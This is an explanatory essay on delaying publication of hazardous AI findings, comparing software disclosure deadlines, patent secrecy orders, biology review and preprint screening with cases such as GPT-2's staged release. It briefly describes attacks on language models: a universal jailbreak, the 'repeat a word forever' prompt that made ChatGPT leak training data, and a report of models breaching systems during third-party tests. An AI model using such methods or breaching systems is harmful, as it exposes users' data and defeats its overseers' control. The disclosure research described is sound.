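# Delaying the publication of hazardous AI research: what a waiting period can and cannot protect

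## What a publication window is

A publication window is a limited period in which only the discoverers of a research finding, and a few people they choose to tell, know about it. The discoverers plan to publish, but they wait so that others can prepare a defence first. Software security researchers have worked this way for decades, and since about 2018 people in AI have argued over whether to do the same with research that could help attackers. The question became urgent in 2026, as AI systems found serious flaws in widely used software and in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private.

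One case from that year involved PHP, an open-source programming language that runs some 70% of websites. In August researchers at the security firm Calif, using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a critical flaw that could let an attacker run code on other people's web servers, and reported it to PHP's maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that a second security firm, Wiz, found the same flaw independently, and that a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security providers then spent two months preparing. On 21 October the maintainers released fixes for this flaw and a related one, and the news became public. Attackers tried to exploit the flaws, but Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) reports that a feared wave of mass website hacks was "largely averted".

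### The four choices

Anyone who sets up a publication window has to decide what to hold back, whom to tell, how long to wait and what will end the wait.

A finding has several parts: the fact that it exists, the method, the code, and the data, which in AI includes a trained model's weights (the numbers that training produces). *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes a scale of openness that runs from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode, to source code with trained models and tutorials. The less a researcher shares, the more skill and computing power others need to reproduce the result, whether they are honest researchers or criminals. Partial release is fairly common, and many groups publish an algorithm's source code but leave out the settings that make it work well.

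Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that PHP's developers had known about one of the two bugs since a security audit in 2024. Work on a repair kept stalling, partly because nobody knew how to use the bug to take control of a server. In 2026 the researchers found a way. For that bug, the embargo (the agreement that everyone who knows will stay silent until the window ends) therefore mostly protected a small piece of dangerous knowledge, that the bug could be used to take over a server.

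Whether to hide the existence of a finding is a separate decision, and AI has made it harder. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer who knew only roughly what an unpublished flaw was about, set AI agents to look for it, and had a way to exploit it well before the public patch. This is one person's experience, but if it holds generally, an announcement like "we have found something serious in this program, details next month" gives away much of what the delay was supposed to protect.

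Withholding results can also leave the public with alarming rumours and without the findings that would reassure them. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers a set of results on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. Rumours built for two weeks, including false claims that RSA, an older and very widely used system, had been broken (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). On 30 November Anthropic published four papers. One described a theoretical attack that would take far too much computation to run, and the other three supported the security of lattice methods.

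A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI partly disclosed a different discovery. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had told the US government. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, but said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and that the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers do not share them. A competent rival now knows that such weaknesses can be found and has some idea where to look.

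The notified group is the people the discoverers tell, and who belongs in it depends on what the defence requires. For PHP, it needed maintainers who could write the fix and companies such as Cloudflare that could prepare protections for websites in advance. For the lattice results, it needed cryptographers who could judge how serious the findings were. As the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), they released *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the day the papers came out. They found that the new attack needs vastly more computation against current standards than the best known attacks, and they advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum encryption.

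Each person added to the group could help with defense but could also leak the information. Brundage and colleagues suggested conditions for joining, such as having established security routines or agreeing to random inspection by other members. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI's five-stage plan, drawn from the PHP episode, lets the maintainers decide who learns first.

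Windows vary widely in length. Ninety days has been a common limit in software security, but in November 2026 Anthropic cut its own window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). A shorter wait for severe flaws makes sense because they do the most damage if somebody else finds them while the software's maker takes three months to repair them.

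Defenders, however, may need a longer window. A software patch may take weeks, but replacing a cryptographic system takes longer because it means changing every product that relies on it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their migration to post-quantum cryptography to take several more years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A window covering that work would last around half a year for these two very well-resourced companies, and presumably longer for a hospital or a water utility.

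A publication window ends when its release trigger occurs, which may be a date, a finished fix, a leak, or signs of attack. The PHP coalition planned to publish when the patches were ready, and Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, judged that it almost managed to. But Chainguard, a software company that knew about the flaws, shipped fixes before the embargo lifted. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, pointed to reports that attackers were already exploiting them. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argued that those reports do not hold up and that the company made the wrong decision. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the official patches. Whoever is right, somebody had to judge signs of attack quickly, on disputed evidence. One member acting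 alone can also end the window for everybody, since anyone can compare a repaired program with the old version and see what changed.

### How a window differs from secrecy, restricted access and commercial delay

A discoverer who chooses permanent secrecy never intends to publish, unlike one who sets a publication window, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI gave neither a date nor a condition for releasing the withheld methods. They did say that they were consulting the government on what to disclose and when, so more may come out. For now, an outsider cannot tell whether this is a long window or the start of permanent secrecy, and any embargo without a release date or condition will have the same problem.

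Restricting access to a model is a different measure, because it controls the use of a tool but lets knowledge about the tool circulate. Brundage and colleagues called the usual arrangement central access licensing. Customers use a capability through the provider's computers and never receive the underlying code. The provider can limit the speed of use and forbid harmful purposes for as long as it likes. The PHP case involved both measures. OpenAI gave selected open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that it otherwise restricted, and what the researchers found with its help was then embargoed. The two can also blend, as when OpenAI published a paper about its language model GPT-2 in 2019 but did not immediately release the full model.

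Companies also delay publication to protect a commercial lead. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2018 that AI researchers who withheld results usually did so to protect intellectual property, for instance because they feared a competitor would get to the next result first. They warned against using worries about misuse as an excuse for this kind of secrecy and asked anyone who restricts research to give the reasons publicly. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) raises the same concern and suggests that established processes for publication decisions would make the excuse harder to use.

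A delay meant to prevent harm can look the same to outsiders as one meant to protect a company's commercial position. One fairly good test is whether anyone outside the company is using the time to prepare. If the company has notified no outside group and is not waiting for a particular defence to be finished before it publishes, it is hard to see what the delay protects other than the company's position.

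### Capability findings and safety findings

Everything so far concerns capability findings, which show or teach what an AI system can do. Some of these are harmless to publish. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in production. When a capability finding does threaten real systems, the case for a window is that the details would help attackers, and the people who can fix the problem are few enough to tell in private.

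Safety findings, which concern how an AI system fails, misbehaves or can be attacked, fit that pattern less well. In late July 2026 the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular regarded the breaches as a single issue, but the four companies disclosed separately, with Google last. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) traces how the public learned of it in stages. During those weeks, a regulator would have wanted to know, as would a business deciding how much freedom to give one of these models on its own network. Neither needs to wait for a patch to act on such news; the business, for example, can give the model fewer permissions.

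The clearest attempt to write this difference into a rule is the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that Transluce, a non-profit AI evaluator, adopted in August 2026. The policy separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A problem counts as a security vulnerability only if it is clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable, gives malicious actors real help in causing near-term harm, and has a specific, feasible technical fix. Transluce generally reports these vulnerabilities to the developer first and makes them public within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making an honest effort to fix the problem.

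Behavioural flaws include flattery of users, manipulation, deception, and harm to users' mental health. Transluce does not promise developers advance notice of these flaws and decides case by case. It considers whether a fix exists or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, and whether the developer is likely to act within a reasonable window. It also considers whether withholding the finding would protect the public, since publishing it might help people choose safer products without giving attackers anything useful.

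Some findings both expose a safety failure and help attackers. One example is a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to ignore its safeguards on almost any request. Publishing its wording would let attackers use it, and Transluce treats it as a security vulnerability. Transluce's policy also says it may give developers more detail than the public, and may permanently withhold specifics that would mainly benefit attackers, such as instructions for making dangerous biological material. Researchers can therefore warn the public about a discovery early, publish most of the technical details after a window, and withhold a few permanently.

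### How the idea entered AI research

In their 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues asked whether it might be right for AI researchers to "abstain from or merely delay publishing" some findings for security reasons, and they pointed to computer security as a precedent. Machine learning researchers at the time published nearly everything, often with code, and Brundage and colleagues valued that openness. The report grew out of a February 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford, and its 26 authors included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic.

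They deliberately left the question open. In an appendix they listed questions that a rule for disclosing flaws in AI systems would have to answer, such as whom to notify, how much notice to give, and what would serve as a patch. They also imagined coordinating bodies that would hold back a paper until defences were ready but let the researchers keep the credit for being first.

A year later the discussion had partly shifted from preventing publication to timing it. In March 2019 the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and research groups, hosted a dinner with OpenAI at which guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley concluded from the dinner that one laboratory's refusal to publish might delay similar research by only a few months or years. They found it more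 realistic to think about delays and the defences they make possible. The guests did not agree on a norm. In a survey of 20 researchers, which the organisers called unscientific, openness in almost all cases, review before publication, and sharing within trusted circles each had sizeable support.

Whittlestone and Ovadya traced part of this disagreement to beliefs about whether withholding research works. Sceptics expect another group to develop and release the same thing anyway, while supporters think even a temporary delay can matter if defenders use it. Both can be right about different findings, so the case for any particular window depends on whether waiting reduces the risk or mainly slows defenders.

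An example with invented numbers shows how a publication window can reduce exposure to attack. Suppose a team publishes a software flaw immediately. Attackers need 5 days to build a working attack, while defenders, who can all start at once, need 30 days to protect every system. Some systems are therefore exposed for 25 days. Now suppose the team notifies a limited group of defenders and waits 40 days before publishing. Only that group can work on protection during the wait, so the last system isn't safe until day 50. Attackers start on day 40 and are ready on day 45, which reduces the exposure to 5 days.

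But suppose an attacker finds the same flaw independently on day 10 and tells nobody. The attack is ready on day 15 and the defence still takes until day 50, so the exposure is 35 days, ten more than with no window. The wait shortens the exposure only if it delays attackers longer than it delays the defence. Here it delays the defence by 20 days, and attackers by 40 days in the lucky case and 10 in the unlucky one.

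## How patents, software security, biology and preprint servers time publication

Software researchers set their deadlines with this kind of race in mind. Patent offices, funders of biological research and preprint servers also have rules about when a finding becomes public, but they wrote those rules for other purposes. A waiting period taken from one of these fields, such as 18 months or 90 days, is a poor guide to how long an AI finding should wait unless the reason for it also applies to that finding.

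### Patents: 18 months, then publication

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time. In return, the inventor has to describe it in enough detail that a person with ordinary skill in the field could make and use it. The description is part of the patent application, and examining an application can take years, so patent law has to specify when the public may read it.

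Under section 122(b) of the US patent statute, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) publishes a patent application promptly once 18 months have passed since the earliest filing date the applicant relies on. For example, if an inventor files in Germany in January 2026 and files for the same invention in the US that December, relying on the German date, the US application becomes public around July 2027, seven months after the US filing. Applicants can ask for earlier publication. The USPTO does not publish provisional applications (placeholders that secure a filing date), applications for design patents, or applications that the inventor drops before the 18 months are up.

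The delay gives applicants time to decide whether an invention is worth pursuing and to withdraw the application before it becomes public. Competitors still learn about the invention before the office grants the patent. Until late 2000, the US published only at the grant, often about three years after filing. Congress moved publication to 18 months to match nearly every other country, and economists have since measured how the earlier publication affected later inventors.

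The delay in publishing patent applications has nothing to do with danger. The patent office holds an application for a fixed time and then releases it, without notifying a select group first. Inventors don't have to keep quiet in the meantime and may describe the invention at a conference the day after filing.

The USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication* sets out the narrow conditions under which an applicant can avoid publication at 18 months. The applicant must file the request with the application and certify that no application for the same invention has been or will be filed in another country, or under a treaty, that requires publication at 18 months. The applicant must actually intend not to file abroad, so being undecided is not enough. An applicant who later decides to file abroad must either withdraw the request first or notify the office within 45 days of the foreign filing. Otherwise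 the office treats the US application as abandoned.

A patent application with a valid request for nonpublication stays private until the office grants a patent. In exchange, the inventor gives up patents in most of the world, which probably helps keep such requests rare.

### Secrecy orders: one year, renewable without limit

Patent law handles dangerous inventions separately, through secrecy orders, which forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. The US first used them in the First World War and again in the Second, both times temporarily. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes how they became permanent. In 1951 the US was about to sign a peace treaty with Japan, and the return to peacetime would have opened every application then under a secrecy order. Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act that year, reasoning that people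 in peacetime also invent things useful in war.

Staff at the patent office screen new applications against a list of sensitive subjects. The current list is classified, but the non-profit Federation of American Scientists obtained the 1971 edition through a freedom of information request. That edition includes chemical warfare agents, solar photovoltaic generators and inflatable boats. When an application looks sensitive, the office shows it to the defence agencies. Each person who reads it there signs a dated acknowledgement that goes into the file, which would help the government trace a leak.

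Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the patent office must issue a secrecy order if a defence agency concludes that publishing a private invention would be detrimental to national security. If the government has a property interest in the invention, an order is required even if the head of the interested agency thinks only that publication *might* be detrimental.

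The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes three types of secrecy order. The mildest controls exports but lets the inventor file in certain foreign countries and make fairly wide use of the technical data. Another treats the contents like any other classified material, and a general order covers whatever the first two do not. The office still examines an application under an order but stops short of granting the patent. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent and any claim against the government, and can be fined or imprisoned.

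An order lasts at most a year, and the agency can renew it only by determining that the national interest still requires secrecy. (Orders made in wartime last until a year after hostilities end, and orders made in a declared national emergency last until six months after the emergency ends.) On paper, then, a peacetime order looks like a publication delay of up to 12 months that ends in release unless the agency renews it.

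In practice, secrecy orders are nearly always renewed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of patent office figures, lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of September 2024. Over the preceding year the office imposed 356 new orders, up from 125 the year before, and rescinded 40. About 6,150 orders were in force when that year began, so an order had roughly a 1 in 150 chance of being lifted. In fiscal 2021 the office lifted none. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney, gives a more recent total of 6,543.

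Most of these orders cover work that the government did or paid for, where the inventors presumably expected secrecy. But according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, the government can also impose one on an invention that a private person made and owns without public support. Of the 674 new orders the office imposed in the five years to September 2024, 76 were of this kind.

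Private inventors have little recourse. They can petition the patent office to lift or loosen an order, but the office forwards the petition to the defence agency for a decision. They can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, although Nestor notes that inventors who don't know why the government chose their application will struggle to contest the choice.

They can also claim compensation. If they and the agency can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of the amount it considers just. A congressional committee concluded in 1980 that this right was "more illusory than real". In one of the few cases on record, two inventors who sued the Air Force settled in 2015 for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

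Nestor argues that orders on private inventors may also violate the US Constitution as a prior restraint (a ban on speech before it occurs). Courts have hardly tested this argument because few private inventors receive orders, fewer sue, and an inventor who waits until the government lifts the order may no longer have standing.

Nestor's other, more practical criticism is that a secrecy order may arrive after the invention is already public. US patent law lets inventors reveal an invention and still apply for a patent within a year, and a reform that took effect in 2013 widened that allowance. Nestor would narrow the allowance for sensitive inventions and, in fairness to inventors, tell them more about which inventions count as sensitive. But a detailed public list would also reveal the US military's concerns to foreign governments.

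For AI research, the most important limit of secrecy orders is that they apply only to patent applications. The law does not cover a researcher who finds a weakness in a cipher and writes a paper about it without applying for a patent. Most AI findings reach the public through papers and company websites, so the one old legal mechanism for delaying dangerous inventions would miss nearly all of them.

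### Software: a deadline that also puts pressure on the maker

In software security, a publication deadline gives the maker of a program time to repair a flaw and a reason to hurry. A company can put off the repair if it knows the researcher will stay silent until it is done. If the researcher will publish on a known date regardless, a company that delays risks the flaw becoming public before it is repaired. No law sets these deadlines; whoever finds the flaw or coordinates the report chooses the date and announces it.

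One of the oldest disclosure policies in software security belongs to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports of security flaws between researchers and software makers. CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. It can change the date in unusual circumstances, such as when attackers are already using the flaw or the fix requires changing an established technical standard.

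The organisations that distribute Linux, the open-source operating system, work to a much shorter limit. Their security teams share a closed mailing list for flaws that are not yet public, and anyone who reports a flaw there has to accept an embargo of no more than 14 days. The short limit is sensible because many organisations read the list, so a secret posted there could easily leak. Members also often need only to package and test a repair that somebody else has already written, which takes days rather than months.

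The best-known deadline is the 90 days set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, whoever makes it. In 2021 the team added 30 days for users to install the fix (the "90 + 30" policy). It dropped the extra days on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, fixed or not. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

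Under "90 + 30", Project Zero published the technical details on day 50 if a company released its repair on day 20, on day 115 if the repair came on day 85, and on day 90 if there was no repair by then. Under the new rule, it publishes on day 90 in all three cases. For the company that released its repair on day 20, that is 40 days later than before, although the company can ask for earlier publication and Project Zero will agree.

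The old policy assumed that releasing a patch doesn't immediately reveal the flaw it fixes. Silvanovich thinks this is no longer true, because attackers can use language models to work out the flaw from the patch almost at once. The 30 extra days therefore protect very little and may give users "a false sense of secrecy". Users' safety then depends on the patch gap, the time between a patch's release and its installation, which withholding the technical details doesn't shorten. Silvanovich also cites the growing chance that someone else will find the same flaw during the wait.

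Project Zero's workload is another reason for the change. The team now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year. Under the old rule, it had to agree with each company on whether a flaw was fixed, which could take several rounds of messages. It will still track repairs, but they no longer affect the publication date, so both sides can automate the process.

When Project Zero asked the companies that receive most of its reports about timing, their main worry was that a sudden move to a 30-day deadline would expose unrepaired flaws to attackers while companies were still speeding up their repairs. They also warned that engineers would rush to fix whatever Project Zero had reported and leave worse flaws from other sources waiting. A company that cannot meet a deadline may also stop trying to, so any deadline works as pressure only on those able to respond.

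Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic announced the shorter deadlines described earlier, which apply only to reports made from 1 January 2027. It gave much the same reason, that different AI models increasingly find the same flaws, but its rule is rather different.

Anthropic still withholds full technical details after a patch is available, but now for 30 days instead of 45. It evidently believes this delay protects users, while Silvanovich believes it mostly doesn't. They can both be partly right, because some attackers can work out a flaw from its patch and others need the written explanation. The number who can work from the patch is presumably growing, which favours Silvanovich's view over time.

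Anthropic and Silvanovich also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Anthropic gives software makers less time to fix the worst flaws. Silvanovich would give every flaw the same deadline, arguing that severity affects how much damage a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. That point about severity is correct, but the greater damage is reason enough to fix severe flaws sooner. The better argument for a uniform deadline is that it leaves the researcher and the software maker nothing to argue about.

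Both policies make exceptions for flaws that nobody can repair quickly. Anthropic will negotiate a timeline for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical specification. Project Zero has occasionally done the same for hardware, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in computer processors that became public in January 2018, about seven months after Google's researchers had reported them. A weakness in a widely used cipher would fall under this kind of exception, so the ordinary deadlines offer little guidance on when to publish it.

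Anthropic shortens the wait to seven days once attackers are using a flaw, and it kept that limit when it set new deadlines. The new deadlines do not cover flaws that an AI system has found and no human has reviewed.

Shorter deadlines also shift work onto software maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic says it will include a proposed fix with each report where it can, and will agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days, down from 30.

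In its announcement, Anthropic also admitted that some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, past its own deadline, and that it was giving their maintainers another 30 days. There may be good reasons for each delay, but a deadline that the finder can extend without telling anyone is in effect only a target. Project Zero's automatic date is partly a remedy for this.

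### Biology: review without a publication date

In biology, the main worry is that a published experiment might help someone make a more dangerous pathogen. Often there is no flaw to patch, and a vaccine can take years to develop, if it comes at all, so a wait of 45 or 90 days would rarely give anyone time to prepare. US policy has instead relied on reviewing dual-use research (legitimate research whose results could also do serious harm) case by case, preferably before it starts.

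The US government issued its first general policy in March 2012, during a dispute over experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The policy covered federally funded research that involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus or the bacterium that causes anthrax, and that also fell into one of seven categories of experiment, such as making a pathogen more harmful or helping it resist a vaccine. Funding agencies had to identify these projects and agree on a plan with the researchers to reduce the risk.

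Such a plan could cover what the researchers would publish, when they would publish it and how widely they would distribute it. If no plan reduced the risk enough, the agency could ask the researchers to remove details from their papers voluntarily, classify the research, or stop paying for it. The policy therefore allowed delay, but it set no standard length for it and no date for releasing a withheld result.

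A companion policy, issued in 2014 and in force from 2015, gave universities and other research institutions a formal role in the process. Researchers had to flag their own projects, and a committee at the institution then decided whether the work was dual-use research of concern. The institution had 30 days to report the outcome to the funder and 90 days to submit a draft plan, and the funder had 60 days to complete it. These deadlines applied only to the reviewers' paperwork, and no research became public when they expired.

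In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services added a separate pre-funding review for experiments expected to create or enhance pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In May 2024 the White House published a policy that would combine this review with the oversight of dual-use research and cover many more pathogens. Institutions would review most dual-use research themselves, and the work most likely to produce a pandemic pathogen would also need approval from the funding department. Institutions had a year to prepare.

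On 5 May 2025, a day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It directed agencies to suspend federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, at least until a new policy was ready. Such research makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible in ways that could endanger the public. The order also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and violators could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy.

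All of these rules work mainly through federal funding, so they largely don't cover foreign laboratories or those that take no federal money. Where they do apply, they can prevent a dangerous result from being produced, which a publication window can't do. A rule about publishing takes effect when a paper is ready, and by then students, colleagues and referees may already know the result.

Journals provide a second check. In 2003, a group of editors from leading journals said they would change or reject a paper if they judged that its potential harm outweighed its benefit to society. This check has no set waiting period either, and the authors can send the paper to another journal.

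### Preprint servers: a quick check at the door

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before other scientists formally review it. Preprint servers exist to make publication fast, so any check for danger has to be quick.

arXiv, founded in 1991, is the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science, and it carries much of the research on AI. Its moderators check that a submission is a genuine piece of scholarship and belongs in the subject area its authors chose. A paper that arrives by early afternoon on a weekday, US Eastern time, normally appears that evening, though moderators can hold one for longer if they have doubts. These checks are about quality and relevance. Moderators do not routinely ask whether a paper would help an attacker.

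Two preprint servers for the life sciences do screen papers for hazards. Screeners at bioRxiv, which covers biology, check for plagiarism, unscientific content and material that might threaten health or biosecurity, usually within about two days. Screening at medRxiv, its medical counterpart, takes more like four or five days. The screeners there worry less about attackers than about patients, who might take an unproven drug or refuse a vaccine because of a paper that turns out to be wrong.

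When the screeners consider a paper too risky, they decline to post it and may advise the authors to go through a journal's peer review first. They don't set a waiting period, notify anyone who could prepare a defence, or arrange to review the paper again later. They also can't stop the authors from posting it on their own website. A refusal therefore delays publication only if the authors accept it or the next outlet they try also refuses.

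Posting a hazardous paper by mistake is hard to undo. Authors can withdraw a preprint, but the earlier version normally stays available on these servers, and readers will already have copied it. The decision whether to release a hazardous paper therefore has to be made before posting, but nobody is responsible for making it on the server that carries most AI research.

Science journals also use "embargo" for a practice unrelated to hazard. They send forthcoming papers to reporters some days in advance, on condition that no story appears before a set hour. This gives reporters time to read the paper and call other scientists, and gives the journal a burst of coverage. Early access goes to people who will publicize the paper rather than people who could defend against a hazard it describes, and the paper comes out at the set hour whatever its contents.

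### Fixed clocks and open-ended reviews

When the publication date is fixed in advance, a finding becomes public unless somebody stops it. CERT/CC can publish on day 45, and the patent office at 18 months, without a further decision. But if a case-by-case review decides to withhold a finding, it stays hidden until somebody decides to release it.

A fixed deadline can expire before the defence is ready, so that attackers learn about a flaw they can still exploit. A review with no deadline can keep a result hidden long after the danger has passed, because nothing forces anyone to look at it again. Which mistake is worse depends on the finding. Software security can tolerate the risk of publishing too early because its cases are numerous and fairly alike, a repair is usually possible, and 90 days was for a long time a reasonable estimate of how long the repair would take. Biologists deal with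 fewer and more varied cases, and publishing too early could do far more harm.

Patent secrecy orders show that setting an end date isn't enough. They expire after a year unless renewed, and almost all are renewed. The agency that wants the secrecy can extend it on its own judgement, while the inventor bears most of the burden. Project Zero's deadline is effective because the software company, which would usually like more time, cannot extend it. A waiting period for AI research would need a similar restriction, because an announced length of 30 or 90 days means little if the people who benefit from the delay can renew it by themselves.

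AI research produces findings of both kinds. A flaw that a model discovers in a web server is an ordinary software flaw, and the existing deadlines suit it well. A new method for breaking a widely used cipher is closer to the biological cases, because the defence may take years and the next such finding may look different. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement of December 2026 follows the pattern of the biological cases.

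| Field | How long the wait lasts | What it is for | Who sets it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, ordinary applications | 18 months from the earliest filing date; until grant if the applicant opts out | Time for the applicant to decide, and early notice for competitors | Congress | The date, or the grant of the patent |
| Patents under a secrecy order | One year, renewable without limit; longer in war or a national emergency | National security | Defence agencies, through the patent office | The agency no longer asks for secrecy |
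| Software security | 14 days (Linux distributors' list), 45 (CERT/CC), 90 falling to 30 by 2028 (Project Zero), 30 or 45 from 2027 (Anthropic) | Time to repair, and pressure on the maker to do it | The finder or coordinator | The date; often sooner if attacks begin or the flaw becomes public |
| Dual-use biology | No standard length | Keeping dangerous work from starting, or its details from spreading | Funders and research institutions; journals for their own papers | A decision in each case |
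| Preprint servers | Hours to about five days | Screening for quality; on bioRxiv and medRxiv also for hazard | The server | Posting or refusal |

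## What AI developers have held back so far

AI developers have no common rule for how long to hold back a dangerous finding, so each company has decided for itself. A handful of cases are on record, and the oldest, OpenAI's 2019 release of the language model GPT-2, is still the best documented.

### GPT-2: four sizes over nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could continue an opening sentence or two with several paragraphs of fairly coherent English, which was new at the time. OpenAI had trained four versions, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It published only the smallest and withheld the other three, along with the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media.

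At first, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company was delaying the release of the larger GPT-2 models or refusing to release them. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, notes that in February 2019 OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May, OpenAI began calling the plan a "staged release" and published the 355-million-parameter version. It released the 774-million-parameter version in August and the largest in November.

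*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the nine months. It gave four outside research groups access to the larger versions of GPT-2. One group, at Cornell University, showed people hand-picked fake news stories that the model had written. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, much the same as real New York Times articles. When the Cornell researchers repeated the test without picking the best stories, credibility differed less between the two larger versions than between the 355-million-parameter version and the second-largest, which weakened the case for holding the largest one back.

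OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the largest GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy, although retraining the model on a different kind of text could make its output harder to detect. Its staff monitored forums known for disinformation and found people discussing misuse, but few concrete plans and no clear sharing of malicious code. OpenAI thought press coverage of its own announcement had prompted the discussion, which had died down by mid-May. The staff could not see what state agencies and other skilled groups were doing, but they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

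In late May another team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, published Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news, after less than two months' work. The team withheld the largest version from the public but sent it to researchers who asked by email.

In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest version of GPT-2 and intended to publish it. The work took him about 200 hours and about $43,000 worth of computing, which Google provided for free. Leahy dropped the plan after talking to OpenAI and to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. His copy also turned out to be considerably weaker than the original.

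On 22 August two graduate students at Brown University published a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. By the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, it was slightly worse than OpenAI's largest version and better than the second largest. The software company Salesforce released a model of similar size in September. OpenAI released its own on 5 November, and one interviewee told Shevlane that the copies had contributed to the decision. Withholding the largest model therefore kept that level of ability from the public for about six months. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, motivated people could reproduce the rest.

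Observers disagreed about whether the wait had achieved anything, partly because they wanted different things from it. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) records complaints that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention and should rename itself "ClosedAI". Rowan Zellers, the lead author of Grover, told Shevlane that the delay did harm because researchers could not develop defences against a model they could not study. The researcher who persuaded Leahy didn't think that releasing GPT-2 would do much direct damage, but he wanted AI laboratories to get used to caution before they built something really dangerous.

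By that last standard, the release had some success. Crootof lists several developers that limited their own releases in the following months, including the start-ups Hugging Face and AI21 Labs. It is much harder to say whether the delay prevented any misuse. OpenAI saw no notable misuse, but one would expect that both if the delay had worked and if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely, since OpenAI also saw no surge of misuse after the Brown students published their copy, though it had only eleven weeks to look.

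A staged release can also fail much faster. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

The term "staged release" has become vaguer since 2019. The blog post *Staged release* points out that most leading developers now keep their weights on their own servers, and that the term can mean almost any limited initial release, such as one with fewer users or fewer features. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to a model with strong hacking skills.

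### Advance notice of attacks on language models

Researchers who find ways to attack language models have mostly timed publication the way software security researchers do. The first prominent case began in July 2023, when Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely if a prompt contained the word "poem" several times. When told to repeat the word forever, the model did so for a while and then began producing other text. Some of that text was copied exactly from its training data and could include a real email address and phone number.

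Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, estimate that about $200 was enough to extract several megabytes of training data from the model. On 31 July they understood what they had found. They sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the usual 90 days. They also sent early drafts to the creators of the publicly available models they had studied, including LLaMA and Mistral.

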